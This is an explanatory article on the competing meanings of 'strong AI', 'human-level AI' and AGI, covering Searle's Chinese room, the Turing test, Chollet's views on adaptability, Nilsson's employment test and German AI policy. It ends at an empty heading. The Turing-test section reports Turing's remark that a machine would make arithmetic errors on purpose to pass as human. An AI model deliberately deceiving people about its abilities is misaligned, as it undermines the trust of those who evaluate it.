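# Strong AI and human-level AI: what the terms mean, and what human-like adaptability would require

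## Three things the labels can mean: having a mind, matching human abilities, learning as people do

"Strong AI" and "human-level AI" are names for artificial intelligence that would equal a human being in some respect. Artificial intelligence (AI) is, roughly as the computer scientist Marvin Minsky defined it in 1968, the science of building machines to do tasks that require intelligence when people do them. Since the 2000s, a newer label, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has largely replaced the other two. None of the three labels has an agreed meaning. Writers differ mainly over the respect in which the machine should equal a person, and most ask whether it has a mind, whether it can do what people can do, or whether it can learn what people can learn.

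The label "strong AI" originally concerned having a mind. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. A second meaning is matching human abilities, regardless of what goes on inside the machine. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, compares nine accounts of AGI and related ideas. It attributes one of them to Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, and defines it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. A third meaning is learning as people do. The same paper includes Murray Shanahan's 2015 description of AGI as AI that has no special task but "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human".

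We don't usually need to separate these questions when talking about people. An accountant, for example, has a mind, can do accounts, and learned how to do them. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why treating the questions as one is misleading for machines. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, so they must have some general capacity for picking up skills. A chess program may have no such capacity, because its skill may come entirely from its programmers.

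### A calculator, an office system and a fast learner

A pocket calculator adds and multiplies faster and more reliably than any person, but it does nothing else that people do, and it doesn't learn from use. As for having a mind, Searle held that an adding machine understands "exactly nothing", and few would disagree with him about calculators. He took the common remark that it "knows how" to add as a metaphor that comes from extending our own purposes to our tools.

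The calculator shows how little it takes to beat every human at something. It would outscore everyone on arithmetic alone and so belong at the top of Morris and colleagues' grid of systems, but they place calculator software at Level 0, "No AI". A scale of performance can't justify that placement. Chollet gives a better reason for it, which is that a program carrying out a procedure already proven correct never faces uncertainty, so it has nothing to adapt to.

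Suppose a company trains a system on every task its office staff perform, including handling invoices, contracts, complaints and the holiday rota. The system does each as well as a good employee. Then the tax rules change, or the firm adopts a new booking program, and the system cannot learn the new task from a manual or a colleague's explanation. Engineers have to train it again. The system matches the staff's existing skills but lacks their ability to learn new ones on the job.

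MIRI's *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar system, a "Kludge AI" made by combining the best examples of narrow AI, meaning systems that each do one task or a few related tasks well. According to the essay, the Kludge AI would not have general intelligence, because it could not necessarily deal with fairly arbitrary problems or apply what it had learned in one domain to another. It would also be terrible at most tasks, which makes it easy to exclude. The office system is good at everything on its list, so anyone who defines human-level AI by a list will have trouble excluding it. The essay leans towards a definition of this kind, the "employment test" of the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, and suggests specifying it as a list of economically important jobs with a vocational examination for each. A large enough office system could pass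 every examination and still fail at the first new job created after the list was finished.

How much that failure would matter depends on how fast the work changes. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and his former student Khurram Javed think that no training can be final. Sequoia Capital's podcast summary, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, describes their "big world hypothesis" that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so the agent's approximations of it need constant updating. They have a commercial interest in this view, because their company builds agents that learn continually. But if they are right, the office system starts to go out of date as soon as its training ends.

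The third machine cannot read, count or name a colour at first. It learns each of these from a teacher, with no more instruction than a quick child needs, and later learns bookkeeping and law. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to program an adult's mind. He presumed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has in mind a learner that starts with more knowledge. According to the commentator Ojha, in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, he pictures a future system as something like a brilliant 15-year-old, with an enormous capacity for growth but without comprehensive knowledge.

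The notebook picture probably goes too far. Chollet thinks the blank slate a mistaken model of human intelligence, and observes that people and animals combine plenty of built-in knowledge with their experience. A fast learner that "knows nothing" is therefore best understood as one with no acquired facts or skills. On that first morning it would score zero on the examinations that the office system passes. With teachers and a few years it would pass them too, while the office system would never turn into a fast learner, however long it worked. (A manager who needs the invoices done by Monday should still buy the office system.)

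Neither machine's record shows whether it has a mind. Searle argued that two systems could give equally good answers while only one of them understood anything. Morris and colleagues say there is no scientific consensus on how to tell whether a machine is conscious, and they leave consciousness out of their definition of AGI.

### The Turing test

Turing also wanted to leave the matter out. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. In later versions, the interrogator usually has to tell a computer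 from a person.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questions. People often mistake this figure for the test's pass mark.

The game measures one unusual ability, passing for human in typed conversation. Turing granted that this may be too hard on the machine, which might do something that ought to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. In one of his sample exchanges, the respondent takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621. The correct total is 105721. The error may or may not have been deliberate, but later in the paper he wrote that a machine built for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because accuracy would give it away. The office system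 might do well if its training had included small talk, until an interrogator explained the rules of an invented card game and asked for a move. The fast learner would lose at once because it has no language yet. Morris and colleagues noted in 2023 that AI systems already passed some versions of the test, and concluded that passing is not enough for AGI.

The game also reflects a view about minds. Professor Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture, which Turing quotes, that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing replied that in its extreme form this standard would prevent anyone from knowing that anybody else thinks. People rely instead on "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expected most objectors to accept his game rather than give up that convention. Searle disputed this step in his 1980 paper, arguing that a machine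 could pass the test and understand nothing.

### Generality, performance and adaptability

Performance is how well a system does a given task, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Morris and colleagues score performance against people who have the relevant skill, so they compare a machine's written English only with that of literate, fluent adults. They count a task towards generality when the system reaches a chosen level on it, so a system's measured generality depends on the level chosen. Suppose a system scores at the 60th percentile on eight out of ten tasks and at the 95th on the other two. It handles all ten if the required level is the median, but only two if it is the 90th percentile.

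Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the usual example of generality without high performance. Developers train such a model to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, and the result can answer questions, translate and write programs. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article by the science journalist George Musser, contrasts early language models, which were general but barely articulate, with pocket calculators, which were superhuman but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI had therefore arrived with the early language models. Morris and colleagues had argued against that conclusion in 2023 because a model that attempts everything but is not reliably right is general but doesn't perform well enough. They gave the chatbots of the time the lowest AGI grade, "Emerging AGI".

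*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) cites AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, as a narrow system of very high performance. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms every human across the whole general range of tasks. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not qualify, because Morris and colleagues rate it above all humans only at a narrow task. Dividing systems into just narrow and general is rather coarse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this split and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

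Adaptability is the ability to become competent at tasks and in situations one had no preparation for. A system with very little adaptability can still score high on performance and generality because of how developers usually measure AI. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known right answers that anyone can use to score a system. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists several that researchers commonly give to language models, such as GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming problems).

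Chollet objects that developers can get a program to do well on such tests by writing the solution into it, or by supplying so much training data that hardly anything new remains. He imagines a lookup table that stores every situation it has met with the right response, and treats a new situation like the nearest stored one. Given unlimited examples, even this crude method could master any video game. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years' worth of Dota 2 play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably. It also played a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

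The objection still applies to a longer list of tasks, because developers who know the tasks in advance can prepare the system for each one. The benchmark then measures many skills instead of one. The office system might get a perfect score on such a list.

Usage varies here. Chollet calls adaptability on the human scale "generality". Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among the tasks that a general system must handle, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) makes learning one of ten mental faculties on which to compare a machine with a sample of adults. The office system would rightly score lower under either scheme, but its whole failure would appear in only one entry among many. Burnell and colleagues present the ten results as a profile, which would show the gap, whereas an average over all ten could hide it.

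People use the same labels for different questions. "Strong AI" later came to mean a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, whether or not it has a mind. MIRI uses "human-level AI" and "AGI" for the same thing. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who now talk about AGI mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious. The table gives the most common uses.

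| Label | Does it have a mind? | Can it do what people do? | Can it learn what people learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI (mind sense) | Yes; this is the claim | Not part of the definition | Not part of the definition |
| Strong AI (ability sense) | Left open | Yes, across the full range | Usually assumed, as one of the abilities |
| Narrow AI | Left open | Only one task or a few related ones | Not required |
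| Human-level AI | Left open | Yes, but which people and which tasks is in dispute | Depends on the author |
| AGI | Usually left open | Yes, in Legg's account | Yes, in Shanahan's account |
| Superintelligence | Left open | Better than everyone, across the full range | Yes, for Morris and colleagues |

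## Strong AI: first a claim about minds, later a level of ability

Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim, made by some researchers, that a computer running the right program has a mind. The word "strong" described the boldness of this claim rather than how capable the computers were. He contrasted it with "weak" or "cautious" AI, which treats computer simulations of human thinking as a powerful tool for studying the mind because they let psychologists state their hypotheses more precisely and test them more rigorously.

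Searle did not object to weak AI. In *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, Searle (1990) compared it to ordinary scientific modelling, in which a computer helps people study the weather or the economy. He argued against strong AI, which he took to involve two claims.

### The two claims

Searle illustrated them with the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, gets one that is burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people who are asked answer that he did not. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants.

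According to Searle, supporters of strong AI claimed that such a machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand stories. He added in a note that Schank himself need not believe either claim. One claim could be true without the other. If a machine understood stories by a method that no human brain uses, it would have a mind of sorts, but its program would not explain how people understand stories.

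The first claim is also more extreme than it may sound. In 1990 Searle stressed that strong AI takes running the right program to be all there is to thinking. A computer running that program must therefore be thinking, and the claim is not just that it might be. Suspecting that a chatbot may be conscious does not commit someone to strong AI.

### The Chinese room

To test the first claim, Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. He then gets a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes alone. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. Without his knowing, the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story", the third "questions", and the symbols he returns "answers".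 Eventually he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The same people also give him stories in English and ask him questions about them. To an outsider, his English and Chinese answers are equally good, but he understands only the English stories. The English stories matter because they let us compare understanding with rule-following in the same person.

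Searle concluded that a program cannot be enough for understanding. In the room he has everything a program could give a computer, and he understands nothing, so Schank's computer understands nothing either. He was more careful about the second claim. He accepted as an empirical possibility that people understand English by running some program of their own, but said that nobody had yet given the slightest reason to believe it.

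In 1990 Searle set the argument out as three premises, which he called axioms, and a conclusion. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

1. Computer programs are purely formal. They consist of rules for manipulating symbols (syntax).
2. Human minds have contents. Thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore, programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

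To see how the conclusion follows, suppose running some program were enough for having a mind like ours. Such a mind has contents (the second premise), so running the program would also be enough for having contents. But the program supplies only syntax (the first premise), so syntax would be enough for semantics, which the third premise rules out.

The first premise describes what computer scientists ordinarily mean by a program. The same program can run on any hardware able to carry out its steps, and Searle's 1980 paper cites Joseph Weizenbaum's demonstration that a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones are enough. Few people deny the second premise, although one objection on Searle's list is that mental contents are a prescientific illusion. Most of the dispute concerns the third premise.

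The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked Searle's argument in the same issue of *Scientific American*. As Searle reports their objection, they imagined someone who denies that light is electromagnetic because shaking a bar magnet in a dark room produces no visible light. That person would be wrong, and it took scientific investigation to show what light consists of. The Churchlands suggested that shuffling symbols might also produce a meaning too faint for the man in the room to notice, and that later research might show that semantics consists of syntax.

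Searle answered that magnets have physical effects that physicists can investigate, whereas 0s and 1s, considered purely as symbols, have no effects beyond causing the program's next step. He added that nothing in the symbols determines their meaning. If he got bored in the room, he could decide to treat the same symbols, handled by the same rules, as chess moves, and a woman looking in through the window could read them as stock market predictions.

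The chess example is probably his best defence of the third premise, because it doesn't depend on what the man in the room notices. But it may prove less than he thought. Anyone who read answers about restaurants as chess moves would soon find most of the moves illegal, unless they changed the code for translating answers into moves each time. The structure of a program may therefore limit what its symbols could sensibly stand for. Neither side has settled whether such limits could ever amount to meaning.

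### Replies to the argument

Searle had presented the example to researchers in artificial intelligence, and he labelled their replies by where he had heard them. The best known is the systems reply, from Berkeley. According to this reply, the man is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle responded by asking his critics to imagine that the man memorises the rules and symbols, does all the work in his head, and leaves the room. The whole system would then be inside the man, Searle argued, and he still would not understand Chinese.

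A supporter of the reply could say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objected that the only reason to believe in the second subsystem is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers prove understanding. He also thought the same reasoning would apply to things nobody wants to say understand anything, such as a stomach, which also processes information at some level of description.

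The memory trick is the weaker part of this answer. The system is part of the man, and the man does not understand Chinese, but it doesn't follow that the system doesn't understand it. A part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a man's heart weighs 300 grams and the man does not. The room therefore doesn't prove that nothing in it understands Chinese. The complaint about the missing evidence is stronger, because the systems reply gives no independent reason to think that something in the room does understand Chinese.

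At Yale, Searle heard the objection that the computer's problem was being cut off from the world. If it were inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the arms and legs, but he doesn't know that and follows his rules as before. He also pointed out that this robot reply concedes that a program alone is not enough for understanding, since it says understanding also requires the right connections to the world. Strong AI as he defined it would then be false. People who favour the robot reply can accept this and still expect robots to have minds.

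The brain-simulator reply, from Berkeley and MIT, supposes a program that simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. Searle found this an odd proposal for a supporter of strong AI, since strong AI's appeal had been that we could understand the mind without studying the brain. He then imagined replacing the computer with a network of water pipes in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. A man opens and closes valves, following an English rule book, and Chinese answers come out. Searle argued that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but omits what neurons physically do to produce a mind.

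He supported this with a comparison that people still repeat. A computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn the neighbourhood down, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. The comparison works only if understanding is like fire in that simulating it doesn't produce it. A simulated adding machine does produce the sum, and supporters of strong AI think understanding is more like adding. Searle would say that the sum means something only to the person reading it, which returns the argument to the third premise.

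In 1990 Searle extended the argument to neural networks, in which many simple units work in parallel. He replaced the room with a gym full of men who speak only English, each doing the job of one or more units, and said that neither the men nor the gym as a whole could learn what any Chinese word means. A single unit working step by step can do any computation that many units can do in parallel, so he saw no reason why the new design should change the result. Today's language models are also neural networks, so if his argument works against Schank's programs, it works against these models too, regardless of how much better their answers are.

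The last of these replies, also from Yale, is that we know other people understand Chinese only from how they behave, so we should say the same of a computer that behaves equally well. Turing's "polite convention that everyone thinks" rests on a similar thought. Searle answered that the question is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. In his view, he must be attributing more than computation and its output, because those can occur without mental states.

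He did concede that if a robot's behaviour were indistinguishable from a person's over a large range, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had mental states, as long as he knew nothing more about it. He would abandon that assumption if he learned that a formal program accounted for everything the robot did. He suggested that we credit apes and dogs with minds partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and partly because we can see that they are made of much the same stuff as us.

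### What the argument leaves open

Searle's conclusion is narrower than people often assume. In 1990 he wrote that he had not tried to prove that "a computer cannot think". On a loose enough definition, he reasoned, anything that a computer can simulate is itself a computer, so our brains are computers, and they think. He also had not tried to show that only living things can think, and he regarded that question as "up for grabs".

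In his 1980 paper, Searle already allowed that people might build a thinking machine. He rejected the claim that a program alone would produce a mind. He said that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think, and that a mind might also arise from quite different chemistry, as it perhaps does in Martians. Some critics replied that engineers would one day build devices with whatever causal processes a mind turns out to need. Searle objected only that this redefined strong AI as anything artificial that produces a mind.

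The argument also places no limit on what machines can do. Searle begins by supposing that a program can answer questions about stories as well as a native speaker. He accepted that a machine could equal people in some field and still lack "intentionality", the philosophers' term for the way mental states are about things. The office system described earlier, which does every clerical task as well as a good employee, could lack understanding just as the room does. So could a more advanced machine that learned new jobs from a manual as quickly as people do. Even if a machine matched every human performance, strong AI in Searle's sense could still be false.

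Conversely, a machine could have some of what a mind has and be able to do almost nothing. The AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". If that were literally true, a thermostat would be such a machine. Searle, who quotes the remark, thought it discredited any theory that implied it, because a theory of the mind ought to explain how people differ from "that hunk of metal on the wall". Whether thermostats have beliefs does not depend on how useful they are.

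### From a claim about programs to a kind of machine

Searle used "strong AI" to name a thesis rather than a machine that someone could build. By the early 2000s, some writers were using the phrase for a hypothetical machine with abilities at or above the human level. A reader who has never heard of the Chinese room will naturally take "strong" and "weak" to describe how well a system performs.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is the best-known example. According to Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Kurzweil used "strong AI" for something very close to what people now call AGI, and he used "narrow AI" as its opposite. This pairing changes the question. Searle's opposite of strong AI was a more cautious opinion about what computer models of the mind can show. Kurzweil's was a system that can do fewer things. (McCarthy and Nils Nilsson wrote of "human-level AI" when they wanted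 a name for the ability.)

In about 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on how to build AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. One drawback of "strong AI" was that its usual opposite, "weak AI", seemed to them needlessly insulting to the people who had built existing systems. Goertzel calls Deep Blue, for example, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, "a rather strong chess player". Kurzweil's use of "narrow" avoided the insult, but they didn't much like setting "strong" against "narrow".

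The second drawback was that philosophers were already using the phrase in Searle's sense. Goertzel sums that sense up as the hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. But that is a rule for judging from behaviour, whereas Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that running the right program is sufficient for having a mind. Searle was willing to follow a rule much like Goertzel's, at least until he learned how the robot worked, but he still rejected strong AI. Goertzel was one of the people who renamed the field, and his confusion of the two ideas shows how hard the phrase had become to use carefully.

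The editors' provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would be too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel says he didn't love it but soon decided it was better than the alternatives. He used it for the book and then promoted it more widely, which helped the term spread. A few years later someone pointed out to him that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term in a 1997 article about future technology and its risks. That is the first known use. This history rests mainly on Goertzel's memory, though he claims less credit than people tend to give him.

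The new name had the advantage of resembling "AI", and it also recalled the *g* factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel still found fault with each of its words, because "artificial" suggests a mere tool, no real system is totally general, and nobody has a completely clear idea of what intelligence is. The name also doesn't refer to minds. Goertzel doesn't list this as a merit, but it is probably the name's most useful feature for anyone who wants to discuss abilities without discussing consciousness.

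### Both senses in use today

The term "strong AI" stayed in use after "AGI" arrived. Course notes from 2019 at Simon Fraser University define strong AI as a system that can do everything a human can do, and weak AI as a system that can do something at least as well as a human can. By that standard a pocket calculator is weak AI, since it is better at arithmetic than any human. These definitions omit Searle's question about understanding and his version of weak AI, in which the computer helps psychologists study the mind.

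Other writers use "strong AI" to mean both consciousness and a level of ability. IBM's *What is strong AI?* (2021), an explainer for a general audience, treats the term as another name for AGI, a hypothetical machine with intelligence and self-awareness equal to a person's and the ability to solve an unlimited range of problems. It adds that strong AI would in time develop "a human-like consciousness instead of simulating it, like weak AI". Its examples of weak AI include Siri and self-driving cars, although it is hard to see how a self-driving car simulates consciousness.

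A definition that combines the two requirements can leave readers unsure which one a machine has failed. Suppose a machine could solve any problem a person can but wasn't aware of anything. Nothing in its work would reveal that it lacked awareness, yet it would be strong AI by the Canadian course notes and not by IBM's definition.

IBM also lists the Chinese room under the heading "Tests of Strong AI", next to the Turing test. But the Chinese room is an argument, and nobody can run it on a machine as a test. If the argument is sound, no machine understands anything just by running a program, whatever answers it gives. The explainer says Searle asserted that computers would never be able to understand or think, but Searle said he had not tried to prove that broad conclusion.

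Germany's government defined strong and weak AI to say which kind it would support. In July 2018 the cabinet adopted a short paper of key points for an AI strategy. A critic in a publication of FIfF (2018), a German association of computer professionals, found it embarrassing that the paper did not define AI. The full strategy, the German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018), followed in November with a definition near the front. It divides AI researchers "in highly abstract terms" into a strong and a weak camp. Strong AI means systems that match or exceed human intellectual capabilities. Weak AI aims to solve specific problems with methods from mathematics and computer science.

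The government chose the weak approach and named five fields that it covered, including robotics, pattern recognition and systems that draw on stored expert knowledge. It used "weak" in the ability sense, and its definition doesn't mention consciousness. A reader who knew the term only from Searle's paper might have thought that Germany planned to spend about three billion euros on computer models for psychological research. Some of the wording still reflects the older debate. The definition includes systems "to simulate and support human thinking", and the list of fields puts "understanding" in inverted commas where it deals with language.

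Later documents kept the 2018 definition while the technology changed. In its update of the strategy, the German Federal Government (2020) reported that planned spending had risen to five billion euros and, in a footnote, referred readers to the 2018 text for the definition of AI. The research ministry, BMBF (2023), published an action plan almost a year after ChatGPT's release and said that it was not a new strategy. The ministry described ChatGPT as a system developed for specific purposes, which would make it weak AI under the 2018 definition. But the same plan listed ChatGPT's broad range of uses among the things that made it special, and in the same year Morris and colleagues placed such chatbots at the lowest level of AGI.

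By 2026 the German government's plans no longer fell clearly on one side of that line. *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (dts Nachrichtenagentur, 2026) reports that a government task force wants German industrial AI to compete chiefly through highly specialised models. The task force also wants secure access to the world's most capable general-purpose systems, called "frontier" models, and support for European alternatives to them. The Hightech Agenda Deutschland, a government roadmap, includes developing a frontier model among its milestones.

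*AGI Preparedness zur nationalen Priorität machen* (2026), by the German digital industry association Bitkom, defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses people in all or nearly all cognitive abilities. Except for the words "nearly all", this is the definition the government gave for strong AI in 2018. Bitkom considers it plausible, though not certain, that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, and wants Germany to prepare for it.

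### An argument that uses both senses

With two meanings in circulation, people can reason from one to the other without noticing. Consider someone who has read about the Chinese room and wants to reassure a worried office worker:

1. Searle showed that strong AI is impossible.
2. A machine that could do everything people do at work would be strong AI.
3. Therefore, no machine will ever do everything people do at work.

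Each premise sounds reasonable on its own, and the conclusion would follow if "strong AI" meant the same thing in both. In the first premise, it has to mean a mind that exists just because a computer is running the right program, since that is all Searle argued against. In the second, it means a machine with the full range of human abilities.

If we keep to the mind sense throughout, the first premise is Searle's conclusion, which we can grant for the sake of argument. The second premise becomes the claim that any machine able to do all human work would have a mind simply because of its program. Searle gave us good reason to doubt this, because the man in the room does a job well without understanding any of it.

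If we keep to the ability sense, the second premise is true by definition, but the first fails because it then means that no machine can have the full range of human abilities, which Searle did not show. The worker can't take reassurance from either reading, because an employer who wants letters answered in Chinese can get good answers from the room.

Someone might try to repair the argument by adding that some work can't be done well without real understanding. That could be true, but it is a claim about performance, so testing it means looking at how machines perform. Critics of the 2026 claims about human-level AI make objections of this sort. The Chinese room can't support the added claim, because anyone who relies on the room has already imagined a demanding task done perfectly without understanding, and would have to explain why other tasks are different.

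The argument has some force for a few jobs. People who confide in a priest or a close companion may want to be understood by someone, and may feel cheated if they learn that they were talking to something without a mind, however good the advice was. For them a mind is part of the service, though most people don't feel this way about work such as invoicing.

The same mistake can happen in reverse, when someone infers a mind from evidence of ability. Suppose a company announces strong AI because its system can do any office job. A customer looks the term up in IBM's explainer, reads that strong AI has self-awareness equal to a human's, and begins to wonder whether switching the system off is cruel. That may be a serious question about some machines, but the company's evidence concerned office work. Showing that the system has a mind would take a separate argument.

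## Human-level AI as doing what people can do

Anyone who defines "human-level AI" by what people can do has to choose which people to use as the standard, because abilities differ a great deal. The standard could be the median adult, an expert, the best person in the world, or all people together. For example, the median adult cannot translate Hungarian, so a machine could match that standard without being able to translate it at all, while a machine that matched a professional translator could do professional work. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition that requires AI to beat "the smartest humans" at every cognitive skill. Anyone defining the term also has to decide which tasks count, whether the machine needs a body, and how to combine its results into one verdict.

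### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson proposed the employment test as a replacement for the Turing test in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He reasoned that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people do, including their paid jobs. The test measures progress as the fraction of these jobs that machines can do acceptably. For example, if machines could do 300 out of 1,500 jobs, AI would be 20 per cent of the way to human-level intelligence.

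According to MIRI, Nilsson decided to count a job once a machine could do it, whether or not any employer had automated it. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did.

In a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) showed students 22 jobs from a list of more than 1,500. The 22 included geographer, paralegal, marriage counsellor, dishwasher and roofer's helper. At least eight are mainly manual, so a program without a body could do at most 14, however intelligent it was.

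The fraction of jobs that machines can do is also a poor guide to how hard the rest are to automate. Nilsson's last slide was a humorous graph, credited to Peter Hart, that showed AI progressing from a 40-year-old diagnostician in about 1970 to a 20-year-old hot-rod driver in 2005, and then to a 10-year-old child at a date marked with question marks. Work that takes people decades to master may be easier to automate than things every child can do.

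Nilsson argued against building a special-purpose system for each job, though that might be the quickest way to raise the fraction. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his call for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. He suggested starting with a system that had minimal, though still extensive, built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning, and then teaching it.

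Adams and colleagues use IBM's Watson to illustrate the trouble with special-purpose systems. Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but using its technology in insurance or a call centre would have required substantial reprogramming. They compare this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. Covering 1,500 jobs this way would take 1,500 engineering projects, plus another for each new job, whereas a teachable system would need only a training course for each.

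However, someone could pass Nilsson's test without following his advice, by building enough special-purpose programs. In the lecture he asked whether some combination of separate skills would "add up to HLAI" (human-level AI) and left the question open.

The test also compares the machine with all workers together. MIRI calls this a bit "unfair", since probably no single person could pass the vocational examinations for a long list of jobs, though an unusually able person might pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each. A machine that did every job would therefore be far more versatile than any person.

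### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at ...". This sets a higher standard of performance than Nilsson's test, because the machine has to do the work better than people and not just acceptably, but it only has to meet that standard for most of the work.

"Most" could refer to jobs, hours or money. Suppose machines outperform people in occupations that employ 40 per cent of workers and pay 60 per cent of wages. They would qualify as AGI by share of wages but not by share of workers. Automation would also change prices. If machines made accounting very cheap, it would make up a smaller share of economic value, and the work that only people could do would make up a larger one. A company that automated more work might therefore move further from AGI, unless it measured everything at the old prices.

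*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, the Google DeepMind paper that supplied the earlier grid of systems, supports the focus on results but identifies gaps (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). Some tasks that require intelligence, such as artistic or emotional ones, have no clear price. A machine also produces economic value only when somebody uses it, and the law might prevent that for reasons unrelated to the machine's abilities. Morris and colleagues also point out that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that the work does not include physical jobs.

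The definition also omits the machine's running costs. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, distinguished human-level AI "at any cost" from human-level AI "at human cost". A system that did a lawyer's daily work better than a lawyer but cost $50,000 a day would replace few lawyers.

OpenAI has not always defined AGI in the same words. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 emphasize AGI less than the 2018 charter did.

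### Making coffee and getting a degree

We could choose one task that requires many abilities at once instead of listing thousands of tasks. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted in 2007 that no robot would ever manage to make coffee in a stranger's home. Goertzel and his colleagues turned this into a test, which MIRI quotes. The robot has to enter an average American home, find the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do, and find the coffee. Foresight Institute's undated essay *AI* treats the test as shorthand for the complexity and adaptability that such a task requires.

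An ordinary adult could pass. A robot would find the unfamiliar kitchen difficult, but developers might reduce that difficulty by collecting data on thousands of American kitchens beforehand. Something similar happened with self-driving cars. MIRI's essay describes a hypothetical AI scientist of the 1960s who would have taken such a car as a sign that AGI had arrived. But according to the essay, Google made its car work partly by first mapping almost every road and parking lot in the country in high detail.

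Goertzel's robot college student test takes longer, because a robot has to enrol at a university, attend classes as people do, and earn a degree. The robot is compared with a graduate, and the university decides how to combine the marks. The requirement to attend classes matters because a language model may have learned the content of the textbooks before term starts. A human student's degree is evidence of learning partly because the student arrived without most of the knowledge.

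The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks to test for AGI, among them cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of them may show that a system is not an AGI, but passing them all may not show that it is one. Likewise, a robot that fails the coffee test, which requires making coffee in a strange kitchen, lacks an ability most adults have, but passing wouldn't show that it can do anything else.

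### Levels of AGI

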